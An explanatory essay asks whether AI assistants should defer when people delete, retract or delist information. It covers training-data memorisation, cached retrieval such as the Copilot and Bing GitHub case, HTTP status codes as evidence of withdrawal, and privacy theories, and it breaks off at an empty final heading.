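# Should an AI assistant use information its owner has since withdrawn?

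## What counts as withdrawn information, and how does an assistant come to hold it?

Withdrawn information is material that someone published or shared and later took back, whether by deleting it, making it private, formally retracting it from a journal or asking for its removal. AI assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot) complicate withdrawal because they work largely from copies, which can outlast the original by years. An assistant defers to a withdrawal when it leaves out some or all of the information as a result. Whether it should depends a good deal on who withdrew what and where the copy is stored.

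Suppose a private person posts about her illness on a public page in March. In April a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves their contents, copies the post. She deletes it in June. In September someone gives an assistant her name and asks about her. The assistant may still be able to describe her diagnosis, even though the post is gone from every place she knows to look.

Posts often disappear like this. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) tracked nearly 5 million public tweets from spring 2023 and found that 18% were no longer publicly visible by mid-June. Half of those disappeared within six days of posting, though a study that stops after about three months will miss slow deletions like hers. The study also sampled just under a million web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. A quarter of the pages captured between 2013 and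 2023 were no longer on the live web by October 2023, but the archive had copied each one before it disappeared. Nine of those 25 percentage points came from whole sites going offline, which may mean only that somebody stopped paying for the hosting.

### Kinds of withdrawal

| Kind | Who acts | What a visitor finds afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted by the author | The author | Usually an error page |
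| Made private | The author or account holder | Nothing, unless the account holder grants access |
| Retracted by a journal | The editors, with or without the authors | Usually the full paper, with a notice against relying on it |
| Delisted | A search engine, usually at the request of the person named | The full page, though a search for that person's name no longer leads to it |
| Removed by a platform or court | The platform, or a publisher under a judge's order | An error page, or an altered text |
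| Replaced by a newer version | The author or publisher | Different text at the same address |
| Closed to AI use only | The site's owner or administrator | The full page, which AI systems may not use |

Deletion and privacy settings look alike from outside but can reflect quite different decisions. For 60% of the vanished tweets Pew studied, the whole account had gone private, disappeared or been suspended by the platform. For the other 40%, the account holder had deleted the individual tweet, which is much better evidence that somebody wanted that particular text gone. About 6% of the tweets disappeared only temporarily, perhaps because an account had gone private for a while.

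Replacement is harder to count, and Pew left changed pages out of its figures. A new version may correct a price or drop the one sentence the author regrets.

Closing something to AI alone is the newest of these acts. According to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026), administrators at business customers can exclude files from the context used by GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant. People with access to those files can still read them. But attempts to shut out AI can also shut out human readers, such as people looking for old local stories in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves web pages. Karl Bode reported at Techdirt in June 2026, citing a Nieman Lab analysis, that more than 340 local US news sites now limit what the archive can copy. Large publishers such as The New York Times and The Guardian had begun blocking it earlier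 because they feared AI companies would scrape it for training data.

### Who the owner is

The owner of a piece of information is anyone with a claim over it. That can be the author, the person described, the rights holder, the publisher, or the assistant's own user, and several of them can have a claim at once. The March example is easier than most because one woman is both author and subject. If her brother had written the post, she might want it taken down while he wanted to keep it up.

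Belgian courts dealt with a split of this sort over a 1994 article in the newspaper Le Soir. The article gave the full name of a doctor who had caused a fatal road accident, and the paper added it to its online archive in 2008. Anyone could find the article by entering the doctor's name in a search engine, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Belgium* (2023). The doctor, who had served his sentence, sued to have his name removed. A Belgian court ordered the publisher to replace the name with the letter X in the online version, and the publisher complained to the European court that this breached his freedom of expression.

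The publisher wanted to keep his archive intact, but the person named in one article wanted the name removed. The publisher lost, though Voorhoof (2023), in *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber): Hurbain v. Belgium*, notes that five of the 17 judges dissented, arguing that delisting would have interfered less with the press. An assistant with a copy of the old version therefore holds a name that its subject has withdrawn, even though nobody has withdrawn the article itself.

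In science, a publisher can withdraw a paper over its authors' objections. In July 2025 the journal *Science* retracted a 2010 paper about a microbe that could supposedly use arsenic in place of phosphorus. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) reports that the editor in chief, Holden Thorp, did not allege fraud. He wrote that the journal's standards had expanded and that it now retracts papers whose experiments do not support their key conclusions. The editors believed contamination explained the result. Most of the authors signed a letter standing by their data and arguing that disputes over conclusions are a normal part of science. One of them, Ariel Anbar, said they had answered the contamination argument 14 years earlier.

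Outsiders also disagreed about the retraction. In Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*, the research ethicist Patricia Foster supported it because other papers were still citing the study and she wanted anyone who opened it to see a warning. The chemist Steven Benner, a sceptic of the result since 2010, thought the paper should stay as a lesson in how science corrects its mistakes. Both assume that people will keep reading it. An assistant that refused to discuss the paper would therefore go further than Foster asked.

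Sometimes the party behind a removal has no claim at all. In June 2026 Google dropped a Press Gazette investigation of Clickout Media from its search results. Clickout is a marketing company that had bought sports news sites and given them AI-generated reporters. Ponsford (2026), in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search*, reports that an entity calling itself DRF Corp had accused Press Gazette of copying its content word for word. The supposed original was a Reddit post about casinos. Press Gazette, which owned the article, kept it online. An assistant that left the investigation out because it was missing from Google would have shown false deference, which means dropping information that its owner never withdrew, or that the withdrawal gave no good reason to drop.

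### Weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs text, most of it collected from the web, through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time so that the model predicts the next word better. If the March post was in the training data, it left some trace in the weights, which all the other training text also shaped, but the finished model contains no file of the post.

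Deleting the post in June does not change that trace. By then, in the terms of *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), the record has already influenced the model's parameters (its weights). A developer who trains a new model on the April crawl in August, two months after she deleted the post, will still train it on that post unless somebody checks the crawl against the live web.

A model often retains very little of any one post in its training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Into the training text they inserted biographies, book passages and other material, choosing at random how often each item appeared, from never to 256 times. Memorisation depended on an item's frequency relative to the size of the whole corpus, so a password that appears once is memorised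 better in the smaller corpus than in the larger one. In six further models they varied when the insertions appeared during training, and found that models can forget material that stops appearing. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) also ranks repetition among the strongest influences on what a model memorises. So a post that nobody quoted is probably hard to recover from a model trained on trillions of tokens, but recovery is more likely if the press picked it up and dozens of sites repeated it.

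There are reasons not to rely on this too heavily. Memorisation grows with model size, and an 8-billion-parameter model is small. Unusual text can also be memorised after a single appearance. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), which used training data free of duplicates, found that documents with more rare words were memorised more strongly. The model could reproduce an entire sequence of Japanese words from a one-token prompt, although that sequence was only one of 260,000 training items. A post that pairs an uncommon surname with an uncommon disease may be closer to that case than the average post is. A failed attempt to extract a passage is also weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it, since the passage may appear when someone samples many answers.

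### Retrieval

Many assistants also fetch documents when a question is asked, from the live web, a search index, a cache (a stored copy of a page) or an archive. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* describes the usual arrangement for an index, in which a crawler covers billions of addresses a day and sends back what it finds, and the search engine matches queries against that collection. AI companies also run their own crawlers. These grew from 2.6% of verified bot traffic in January 2025 to 10.1% in August, according to figures Digiday cites from DataDome, a company whose tools track bots for websites.

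The effect of the June deletion depends on which copy the assistant reads. A request to the live page fails as soon as the page is deleted. An index or cache keeps supplying the April text until the crawler returns or the operator clears the entry, and an archive may keep the text indefinitely.

Lasso, a Tel Aviv company that sells security products for AI systems, ran into this gap in 2024. One of its GitHub repositories, a project folder for storing code, had briefly been public by mistake before the company made it private again. Outsiders who tried to open it on GitHub got an error page, but Microsoft Copilot (a general assistant, separate from GitHub Copilot) still returned its contents, seemingly from a copy that Microsoft's search engine Bing had stored while it was public. When Lasso tried ChatGPT, it sometimes confirmed that the repository existed but gave none of the contents.

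The company then looked for other repositories that had been public at some point in 2024 but no longer were. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) reports that Bing's cache held copies of 20,580 of them, affecting 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM, PayPal and Microsoft itself. The copies contained more than 300 private keys, tokens and other secrets.

These counts come from Lasso, which has a commercial interest in the finding. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* repeated the scale of the finding without an independent count. The larger figure is for material in the cache, and Lasso describes what Copilot actually returned for only a couple of repositories. It still seems safe to accept that Copilot could return cached material from these repositories, since by Lasso's account Microsoft did not dispute it, but rated the issue as low severity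 and called the caching acceptable.

Lasso warned Microsoft in November 2024, and on 11 December Microsoft announced that it had removed the links to cached pages from Bing's results. In a press release of 26 February, Lasso (2025) said that Microsoft also restricted public access to the cache itself in January 2025, though its longer write-up puts both changes within two weeks of the warning. Lasso presents both changes as a response to its report. Microsoft gave a different reason for removing the links. Neowin's *Microsoft follows Google's footsteps, removes cache links from Bing search results* (2024) reproduces a post in which the Bing team wrote that many pages no longer suit cache viewing. Schwartz, in *Bing officially removes cache link from search results*, reports that Microsoft had been testing the removal for months and that Google had dropped its own cache links in February 2024,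 so Microsoft would probably have removed the links anyway.

Whatever the motive, the change cut off people's access but not the assistant's. Lasso and TechRadar both reported that Copilot could still reach the cached data. On 14 January 2025, Lasso tested Copilot on a repository that had disappeared from GitHub after Microsoft took legal action against a group accused of bypassing the safety measures on its AI services, and Copilot returned code from it. The woman who deleted her post can check the page and the search engine and find nothing, yet an assistant can still answer from a copy she cannot open.

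### Memory

An assistant's memory is a store of notes or past conversations about one user, which it carries from session to session. The March post gets there only if a user puts it there. Say a friend pasted it into a chat in April to ask how he could help. When she deletes the post in June, the copy in his chat remains, and she has no way of knowing it exists. He also has a claim to the chat, since it is his conversation. The post is less exposed there than in model weights or a search index, because the assistant normally uses the notes only to answer him.

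Someone who wants an assistant to forget a fact may have to delete it in several places. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and the same fact may also be in a memory summary, an uploaded file or a connected app. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), Copilot mentioned a fact again after it had been removed from the saved memories, because it was still in the chat history. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on assistants with lasting memory, traces the general problem to derived copies. A summary that the system wrote before the deletion can keep the fact, and the deletion tools the survey reviews neither detect nor repair this.

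## How can an assistant tell that something was withdrawn?

An assistant cannot tell from its model's weights alone that something was withdrawn after the developer gathered the training data. In the March example, any trace of the woman's post in the weights is the same as if the page were still up. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the deletion is not in its data. A model can learn of a withdrawal in training only if somebody wrote about it early enough for that text to be in the data. That happens with famous retracted papers, but hardly anyone writes about a private person's deleted post. So the assistant has to look up the page's current state, or somebody has to mention the deletion.

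### Status codes

When a program requests a page, the server answers with a three-digit status code, such as the familiar 404 for a missing page. Under the HTTP standard, the rules for these exchanges published by the RFC Editor, a 404 means that the server did not find the page or is not disclosing whether it exists. The absence may be temporary or permanent, and a site can send a 404 for a page that it still holds but has closed to outsiders. A 404 therefore shows only that this server did not supply the page at this address when the program requested it.

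A 410 ("gone") is much better evidence of withdrawal than a 404. It means the page's absence is probably permanent, and its main purpose is to tell others that the page is intentionally unavailable and that the site's owners want links to it removed. But the HTTP standard's examples are expired promotions and pages about people who have left an organisation, and the owners may not mind if others discuss those. Sites also don't have to send a 410, so a page that returns a 404 may have been removed on purpose too.

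Some sites use the 410 code consistently. Under the State of California's *search engine optimization* guidance, state sites should send a 410 for intentional removals and a 404 only for addresses that never existed. Most operators have less reason to distinguish the two, because Google treats nearly all codes from 400 to 499 alike and drops the page from its index. An assistant that relies on such an index can't tell which code the server sent.

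A server returns the HTTP status code 451 when it refuses access because of a legal demand. *An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles* (Bray, 2016) asks servers to add an explanation naming the party behind the demand and the law it rests on, which an assistant could read. The refusal may come from an internet provider or a search engine when the publisher hasn't withdrawn the text. The code also doesn't establish that the page exists. Some authorities may forbid a site to reveal that they made a demand, so the lack of a 451 doesn't show that there was none.

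Even when a site returns a 200, the code for success, the page may be missing. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) requested 10,307 addresses over three days in October 2026, including some random strings that matched no page. Of the sites that responded to a random address, 13.1% returned a 200. Among real pages that returned a 200, automatic labeling found that 20.9% lacked the main content, though a smaller reviewed sample suggests this figure is a little high. Many of these pages were empty frames that a script was supposed to fill in.

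An assistant can also easily mistake a blocked request for a withdrawal. In the same study, 21.5% of pages returned a 401, 403 or 429 to a simple program, codes for missing permission or too many requests. In 43.5% of those cases, a full browser received a 200, the code for success, from the same address, so blocking a bot doesn't necessarily mean the owner has withdrawn anything.

### Tags, labels and deletion feeds

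A noindex tag in a page's code is only a request that search engines leave the page out of their results, according to Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications*. Anyone with the address can still open the page, so the tag is closer to delisting than to deletion. A separate tag, nosnippet, also keeps Google from using the page as direct input for its AI answers, so it is the clearer signal about AI.

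Neither tag shows when the owner added it. A page may have carried noindex since its first day, with nothing ever withdrawn, and an assistant can rule that out only if it has an older copy without the tag. According to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*, its crawler may also take months to revisit a page and find a new tag. The crawler will never find the tag if the site's robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may fetch, blocks the page.

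On social platforms and forums, a label left in place of a post can show who removed it. "Deleted by its author" is direct evidence that the author withdrew the post, though perhaps only because of a typo. "Removed by moderators" shows that the platform or its volunteers objected to the post, but the author may still stand by it.

X, formerly Twitter, gives developers similar information in bulk. X's *Batch Compliance* service lets a developer upload a list of post numbers and download the reason each missing post is unavailable, such as deletion by the user, an account turned private or a suspended account. Customers on the Enterprise plan can also subscribe to two near-real-time feeds, one for posts and one for accounts. X uses them to report deletions, edits, posts it withholds in particular countries, and reversals, such as a private account becoming public again. Reversals matter because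 some withdrawals can be undone. According to X's *honoring user intent* page, users can restore a deleted account for 30 days but can never restore a deleted post.

X's *Developer Policy* requires anyone who stores posts to delete or change them when they are deleted or changed on X, either "as soon as reasonably possible" or within 24 hours of a request from X or the account holder. The rule covers suspended accounts as well as authors' own deletions, so a developer who follows it will also delete posts that their authors wanted to keep up.

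Some companies detect withdrawals automatically. CivicPlus' *User Privacy Restrictions On X (Twitter) Content FAQs* describes a social media archive for regulated organisations that removes a post by someone outside the organisation once its author deletes it or makes it private. Reddit has its own deletion feed. But such a feed covers only posts on its own platform, so it won't include a news article that quoted a post before its author deleted it.

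### Why pages go missing

The ordinary web has no such feed, and an assistant often sees only an error. Pew Research Center's 2024 study found that a quarter of its sampled pages were gone. Pew drew about 91,000 pages from each year's Common Crawl snapshot and requested them in several rounds in October and November 2023. It counted a page as missing only if the domain had vanished or the server returned one of nine error codes. By that measure, 38% of the pages from 2013 were gone, compared with 8% of those from 2023. The true figures are probably higher, because Pew counted error pages sent with a 200 status code as live.

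It is reasonable to infer that most losses were unintended, although Pew did not ask site owners why their pages had gone. One reason is that some pages disappeared along with their whole sites. Pew also followed links on US government sites and found that 6% led to missing pages. Most of the links it followed pointed to other pages on the same site, and these failed about as often as links to outside sites. An agency that wanted to withdraw a page would probably remove its own links to it, so many of these losses look like neglect.

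Other pages disappear when a site is redesigned or moves to a new address. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) describes a Pakistani school in Tehran whose website lost its visible contents when it moved to a new domain. The paper's author, a former pupil, wanted to save the school's photos for later students.

Newer measurements support this. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked up the 5.4 million addresses in Pew's full web dataset in the Wayback Machine, its public collection of page snapshots. It classed 26% of them as dead, including 16% that had archived copies. An archived copy with no live page is therefore probably too common to be a telling sign of withdrawal. The post also reports on a study of 27.3 million addresses first archived between 1996 and 2021. About 65% were dead by 2023, and for many of those the domain name no longer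 worked either. In Zhang's October 2026 data, 11.8% of the web addresses cited in a set of expert-checked answers were dead by status code. Including addresses that returned a 200 but held an error page, a substitute or a placeholder raises the figure to 16.0%.

Deliberate removals can leave the same trace. According to the Internet Archive, US federal pages on health, education and science disappeared almost overnight in early 2025, as did the web presence of the US Agency for International Development. An assistant that checked these pages would find a copy in the archive and an error on the live web, as it would for a site whose owner forgot to renew the domain.

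A missing tweet is better evidence of withdrawal than a missing web page, because account holders had individually deleted many of the tweets that disappeared during a Pew study. Pew collected 3,000 public tweets every half hour from 8 March to 27 April 2023 and checked each one daily until 15 June. It could tell these deletions from lost accounts because Twitter returned "Not Found" for a deleted tweet and "Authorization Error" when the whole account was unavailable.

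What a missing tweet tells us also depends on who posted it. More than half of the tweets from accounts with the default profile picture disappeared, mostly because the account itself was gone, so their absence is weak evidence that anyone regretted a particular tweet. About 10% of tweets disappear within a week, so even a week-old search index will contain many posts that are no longer public.

### How much a missing page proves

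A small calculation shows how far an error should move an assistant's estimate. The numbers are illustrative. Take 1,000 pages, of which owners have deliberately withdrawn 10. Nine of those return an error, and the tenth redirects visitors to the homepage. Of the other 990 pages, 5% have broken by accident, which makes 49.5. The assistant requests one of the 1,000 pages and gets an error. The probability that somebody withdrew it is

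9 ÷ (9 + 49.5) = 9 ÷ 58.5 ≈ 15%.

The probability that the page had been withdrawn was 1% before the request, so the error is evidence of withdrawal, but an accident is still more than five times as likely. The evidence is weaker for older pages. If 25% of the 990 had broken, which is close to Pew's figure for the whole decade, the probability of withdrawal would fall to about 3.5%.

Better signals change the estimate because they rarely appear when a page has broken by accident. Suppose a third of the nine withdrawn pages return a 410, but only one in 50 of the broken ones do. Suppose also that for a third of the withdrawn pages, the author has said publicly that they took the page down, and that such a statement turns up by mistake for one broken page in 500.

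| What the assistant finds | Withdrawn pages | Pages broken by accident | Probability of withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any error | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| An error other than 410 | 6 | 48.5 | 11% |
| A 410 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| An error and a statement from the author | 3 | 0.1 | 97% |
| The same, if one broken page in 20 attracts a false statement | 3 | 2.5 | 55% |

The third and fourth rows shouldn't simply be multiplied together. A site that sends a 410 may well be acting on the author's request, so the two signals partly overlap.

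The result also depends heavily on the starting figure of 10 withdrawn pages in 1,000, which nobody seems to have measured for the web as a whole. The figure is surely higher for some kinds of page, such as personal posts about illness. If owners had withdrawn 100 of the 1,000 pages, and nine in ten of those returned an error, the probability that a page returning an error had been withdrawn would be 67%.

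### Forged and mistaken claims

The last row of the table is the worrying one because anyone can claim, on a forum or a page built for the purpose, that an article was retracted or that its author regrets it. People embarrassed by accurate reporting have the strongest motive to do this. If an assistant accepted such claims without checking, a forged notice could make it hide a true story from everyone who asked.

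A spurious copyright claim got Press Gazette's investigation of Clickout Media removed from Google's search results. A request to Press Gazette's own site would have shown that the article was still online. An outsider can post a false withdrawal notice almost anywhere, but cannot normally make someone else's server return a 410 (Gone) response. An assistant should therefore give more weight to a notice on the publisher's site or the author's established account than to the same words on a page that anyone could have written.

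This protection fails when a domain gets a new owner. If a small newspaper closes and its domain lapses, a company it once investigated could buy the domain and return a 410 for every old article. A 410 from a domain with a new owner is therefore weak evidence of what the original publisher wanted.

An assistant may also learn of a withdrawal from the user, who might write, "She deleted this post, but what did it say?" The remark is probably sincere, since a user who wants the contents has no obvious reason to invent the deletion. It may still be mistaken, because someone who reaches a block page or uses an old address can easily conclude that an article is gone. Users may also claim to be the author of a text and ask the assistant to ignore it. The assistant usually can't confirm who they are, but a false claim affects only that conversation, whereas a forged notice on the web can affect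 every user whose assistant reads it.

### What an assistant can check during a conversation

In Zhang's tests, a simple request for the original page took a median of 1.6 seconds, against 19.7 seconds for a full browser that runs the page's scripts. Three simple checks can show when the browser is worth using. They flag a response if it has fewer than 930 characters of text, redirects to the homepage, or closely resembles what the site returns for a made-up address. Together they caught 86% of the unusable responses in a reviewed sample, or 79% without the made-up address check, and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. Opening only the flagged pages in a browser brought the average across all pages to 5.8 seconds per page, compared with 20.6 seconds for opening every page that way.

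If the page really is missing, the assistant can make a few more requests to narrow down why. It can try the site's homepage, since a dead domain suggests the page disappeared by accident, and search for the headline in case the article has moved. It can also look for a statement from the author or publisher and, for scientific papers, check a retraction database.

If the page is still live, the assistant can compare it with its stored copy to find out whether the owner has cut or changed a passage. Zhang did a similar check on cited sources and found that live pages no longer supported 5.8% of the claims they had supported in 2023. The figure would have been 21.9% if Zhang had treated every response with an HTTP 200 status as the real page, because most of the apparent changes were block pages, errors and other failures to load.

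X's bulk service is too slow to check posts during a conversation. Its documentation says a typical job on recent posts takes well under an hour and recommends running jobs on a schedule, such as daily or weekly. The developer would have to run these jobs in the background and remove or mark deleted posts before anyone asked about them. During a conversation, the assistant could request a single post directly.

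None of these checks shows why someone withdrew a text, and the assistant can't run them without the text's address. If the friend who pasted the woman's post into a chat in April copied only the words, the assistant will learn of the deletion only if he mentions it.

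## Does taking something back give its owner a claim on an assistant?

An assistant may know that the woman in the March example deleted her post and still have a reason to answer questions about it. She may feel that the post is hers to take back, while the person asking may feel that she published it and can't expect everyone to forget it. The four main views of who is right rest on consent, the public record, the context in which she shared the post, and notice, which means telling the user that she deleted it.

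### Consent

On the consent view, people can withdraw permission to use their words at any time without explaining why, and deleting a post withdraws it. The best argument for this view is that people can't foresee how a post might later harm them. The woman may have had a secure job when she wrote about her illness, and be applying for a new one by June. Gummadi (2017) cites user surveys in which people became less willing to share content as it aged, and less willing still after a change in their lives. *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead* (Higa, Bedikian and Costa, 2025) traces the legal right to erasure to a similar idea, that people should control their personal data.

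Viktor Mayer-Schönberger made a related argument in his 2009 book *Delete*. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he argues that humans have always forgotten by default and that information technology is reversing this. He objects to the change because forgetting lets people grow, learn and forgive, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Why we need to let our online memories go* (2012). His earlier paper, *Useful Void*, proposed a simple rule, backed by law and technology, to make forgetting the default again. His best-known suggestion is an expiry date for information.

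Deletion fits the consent view better than an expiry date does, because the author decides after posting, knowing more. A post with an expiry date disappears on schedule, whether or not its author objects to it by then. Minaei, Mondal and colleagues (2017) point out in *Forgetting the Forgotten with Lethe* that authors can't predict the right date when they post.

Web pages disappear quickly, as Pew's figures show, but crawlers have often copied them first. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Back from Gent* (2010) was therefore only partly right when it replied to Mayer-Schönberger that large commercial databases are fragile, and that markets, regulators and history would soon wipe them out.

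French law comes closest to turning the consent view into a rule. Under French Business Law's *Article L121-4*, an author who has sold the rights to a work can withdraw it from the buyer, such as a publisher, even after publication, but must first compensate the buyer for any loss. An author who later decides to publish the work must offer it to the same buyer first, on the original terms, which presumably discourages authors from falsely claiming regret to get a better deal. Public employees who created a work as part of their job also need their superiors' agreement to withdraw it, according to French Business Law's *Article L121-7-1*.

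This right is narrower than the consent view needs. It binds the buyer but doesn't cover readers, and an AI company that crawled a post has usually bought nothing from its author. The compensation rule is still useful because it lets authors change their minds but makes them pay for the disruption. Leaving out the woman's post would disrupt very little because almost nobody relies on it, but thousands of programmers may rely on a piece of published code, and withdrawing it would seriously disrupt their work. A moderate version of the consent view would therefore weaken an author's claim as other people come to depend on what the author published.

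### Record

On the record view, deleting a text doesn't undo the act of publishing it. Readers may remember what they read, quote it and argue with it. Someone who wants to keep control of a text can choose not to publish it.

Open licences show why people might want publication to be final. According to Creative Commons, which writes standard licences for sharing creative work, an author can't revoke a licence after applying it. Anyone who receives the material may rely on the licence for as long as copyright lasts, even if the author stops distributing the work. Without that guarantee, a teacher who built a course around a licensed photograph might have to scrap it if the photographer changed their mind. The licence text still lets authors stop distributing a work, or offer it on other terms, at any time, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Can You Revoke a Creative Commons License?*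 (2022).

But these licences bind people who chose them, and hardly anyone chooses one for a post about an illness. A copyright licence also doesn't determine whether repeating a diagnosis invades someone's privacy. Even where a licence permits reuse, Lumen Learning's *4.2 Things to Consider after CC-Licensing* notes that people who reuse a work may want to follow its creator's new wishes "as a matter of respect".

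The record view is strongest when the author holds power or is trying to deceive people. Politwoops, which tracks politicians' deleted tweets, had archived more than 1.1 million of them from 10,404 politicians by 2015, according to Minaei and colleagues. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022) describes how bad actors can manipulate a platform by posting and deleting in high volumes, which removes the evidence before anyone can study it. Documenting the Now's *Tweets and Deletes* explains that Twitter's terms let archivists share the ID numbers of tweets but not full collections of the text, and that anyone who used those numbers to download the tweets would get only the ones still online. The people who wrote the tweets, or Twitter itself, could therefore decide what stayed in the record. An assistant that deferred to every deletion would give politicians and manipulators the same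 power over its answers.

### Context

The context view comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who calls it contextual integrity. She developed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), partly to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where people haven't hidden anything. She argues that every setting has norms about who may pass on what to whom, and that using information violates privacy when doing so breaks the norms of the setting the information came from.

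In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, she describes a flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the information moves. The March example looks like this:

| Part of the flow | In April | In September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | The woman | The assistant |
| Recipient | Visitors to her page | Anyone who asks about her by name |
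| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Type of information | Her diagnosis | Her diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | Visitors may read the post while she leaves it up | The assistant answers if it has a copy |

The diagnosis is the same, but three of the five parts have changed. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) says that changing any one of them could alter what people expect. It also argues that developers violate the original expectations when they train a public model on text whose writers never meant it to be that public. This argument fits a support forum with 40 regular readers better than it fits the woman's page, which she had opened to everyone.

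The context view differs from the consent view because, as Nissenbaum (2013) says outright, respecting privacy does not mean that the subject controls the data. On Nissenbaum's view, the woman's deletion is evidence about the norms, since it shows that she no longer offers the post to visitors, but her wish doesn't decide the matter alone. An assistant could wrong the woman in May, while the post was still up, by including her diagnosis in a profile for an employer. A politician who deletes a campaign promise has no grounds for complaint when voters bring it up, because voters expect to discuss such promises.

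Norms are hard to identify for a new technology. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis describes a two-step procedure. The first step is to find an older setting that resembles the new one, as scholars did when they compared search engines to public libraries, and check whether the new flow of information follows its norms. If it doesn't, the second step is to ask whether the flow still serves the purposes of that setting, or broader moral and political values.

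Diamantis, a law professor, thinks judges who applied this procedure would tend to favour companies, which can afford to argue for whichever comparison suits them. An AI company could compare its assistant to a reference librarian, who hands over whatever the collection holds. The woman could compare it to a mutual acquaintance, who wouldn't discuss her illness with a stranger. Both comparisons are reasonable, and they give opposite answers. Diamantis's argument is about lawsuits, but a developer writing rules for its own assistant has the same interest in choosing the librarian, and nobody is there to argue for the acquaintance.

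AI researchers have also used the theory loosely. *Position* (2025), a critique of work on contextual integrity in language models, finds that researchers often replace norms with something easier to measure, such as a list of private data types, a statute or crowdsourced preferences. A developer who trained an assistant that way might teach it to avoid the word "diagnosis" without teaching it when sharing a diagnosis is appropriate.

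### Notice

On the notice view, an assistant should keep discussing withdrawn material and tell the user that its owner has withdrawn it. Patricia Foster wanted this for readers of the arsenic paper. Notice gives the user more than silence or an unmarked quotation would, because the user learns both what the text said and that someone no longer stands behind it. There also seems to be some demand for this on social platforms, since *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy* (Minaei, Mondal and Kate, 2020) cites earlier research in which some users wanted to know when the original owner had deleted content.

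Giving notice of a withdrawal works well when the owner wants to warn readers not to rely on a claim, but badly when the owner wants people to stop knowing something. If an assistant told a stranger that the woman had posted about her illness and then deleted the post, it would disclose the illness and suggest that she was trying to hide it.

### If a reader may repeat it, why not an assistant?

Suppose a neighbour read the post in April and mentions the woman's illness in September, when an acquaintance asks how she is. He may be tactless, but few people would say he had a duty to forget the post because she later deleted it. The company behind an assistant also obtained the post while it was public, and it's hard to see why the assistant should have a duty that the neighbour lacks. This is the hardest objection to deference, because someone can accept that she wants the post gone and still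 deny that her wish binds anyone who has already read it.

The usual reply is that an assistant works on a larger scale than the neighbour, who tells a few people, gets some details wrong, and can decide not to tell her employer. An assistant can give her exact words to anyone who types her name, usually without knowing who is asking. *Privacy in Public?* (2023) makes a similar point about the internet. Because it is permanent and searchable, someone can always reinterpret what a person did there in a later context, yet people keep their old intuitions about what the ways they choose to present themselves should mean.

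The US Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee, a press group, had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The requesters wanted only the parts that were already matters of public record. In its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Court saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. It ruled that the FBI could withhold the file.

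A public fact can be so hard to find that few people will ever learn it, and the person it concerns has a real interest in keeping it that way. Lawyers call this interest practical obscurity. The Court also observed that if the press could have Medico's file, so could anyone deciding whether to hire him or rent him a house. An assistant is in much the same position because it will normally tell a worried friend and a prospective landlord the same thing.

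The case supports deference less than it first appears to, because it decided what the government must hand over under the Freedom of Information Act. A footnote in the opinion separates that question from whether someone could sue for invasion of privacy. According to a US Department of Justice brief on access to records, people have a weaker interest in obtaining government information than in publishing what they already have, and under an earlier Supreme Court case, *Cox Broadcasting*, states can't punish people for publishing public-record information they have already obtained. An AI company that already holds a copy of the post looks more like the publisher than the person requesting records.

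Medico's file also differs from a single post because it was a compilation. The cases are more alike when a user asks an assistant for everything it can find about the woman. The answer might combine her deleted diagnosis with her employer and her street, drawn from pages that no one had put together before.

A bigger problem with the argument from scale is that scale alone can't explain why deleting the post should change the answer. If it's harmful for an assistant to give a woman's diagnosis to anyone who asks, it was harmful in May too, when the post was still up.

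The argument works if we also consider what else the user could find. In May, the assistant only saved a stranger a quick search. By September the page is gone, and the stranger may have no other easy way to learn what it said. Lasso's tests of Copilot showed that this can happen. Deleting the post made her illness hard to find out about again, and the assistant would be almost the only thing undoing that. Her claim is much weaker if a dozen news sites still quote the post, because the assistant's silence would then protect her very little.

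Two justices thought the Court's rule was also too blunt. Harry Blackmun, joined by William Brennan, agreed that the FBI could withhold Medico's file but objected to protecting every private citizen's record as a category. He imagined a candidate for Congress who had been convicted of tax fraud five years earlier. Obscurity would protect that candidate as well as it protects the woman, and voters would be worse off.

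### What people who delete want

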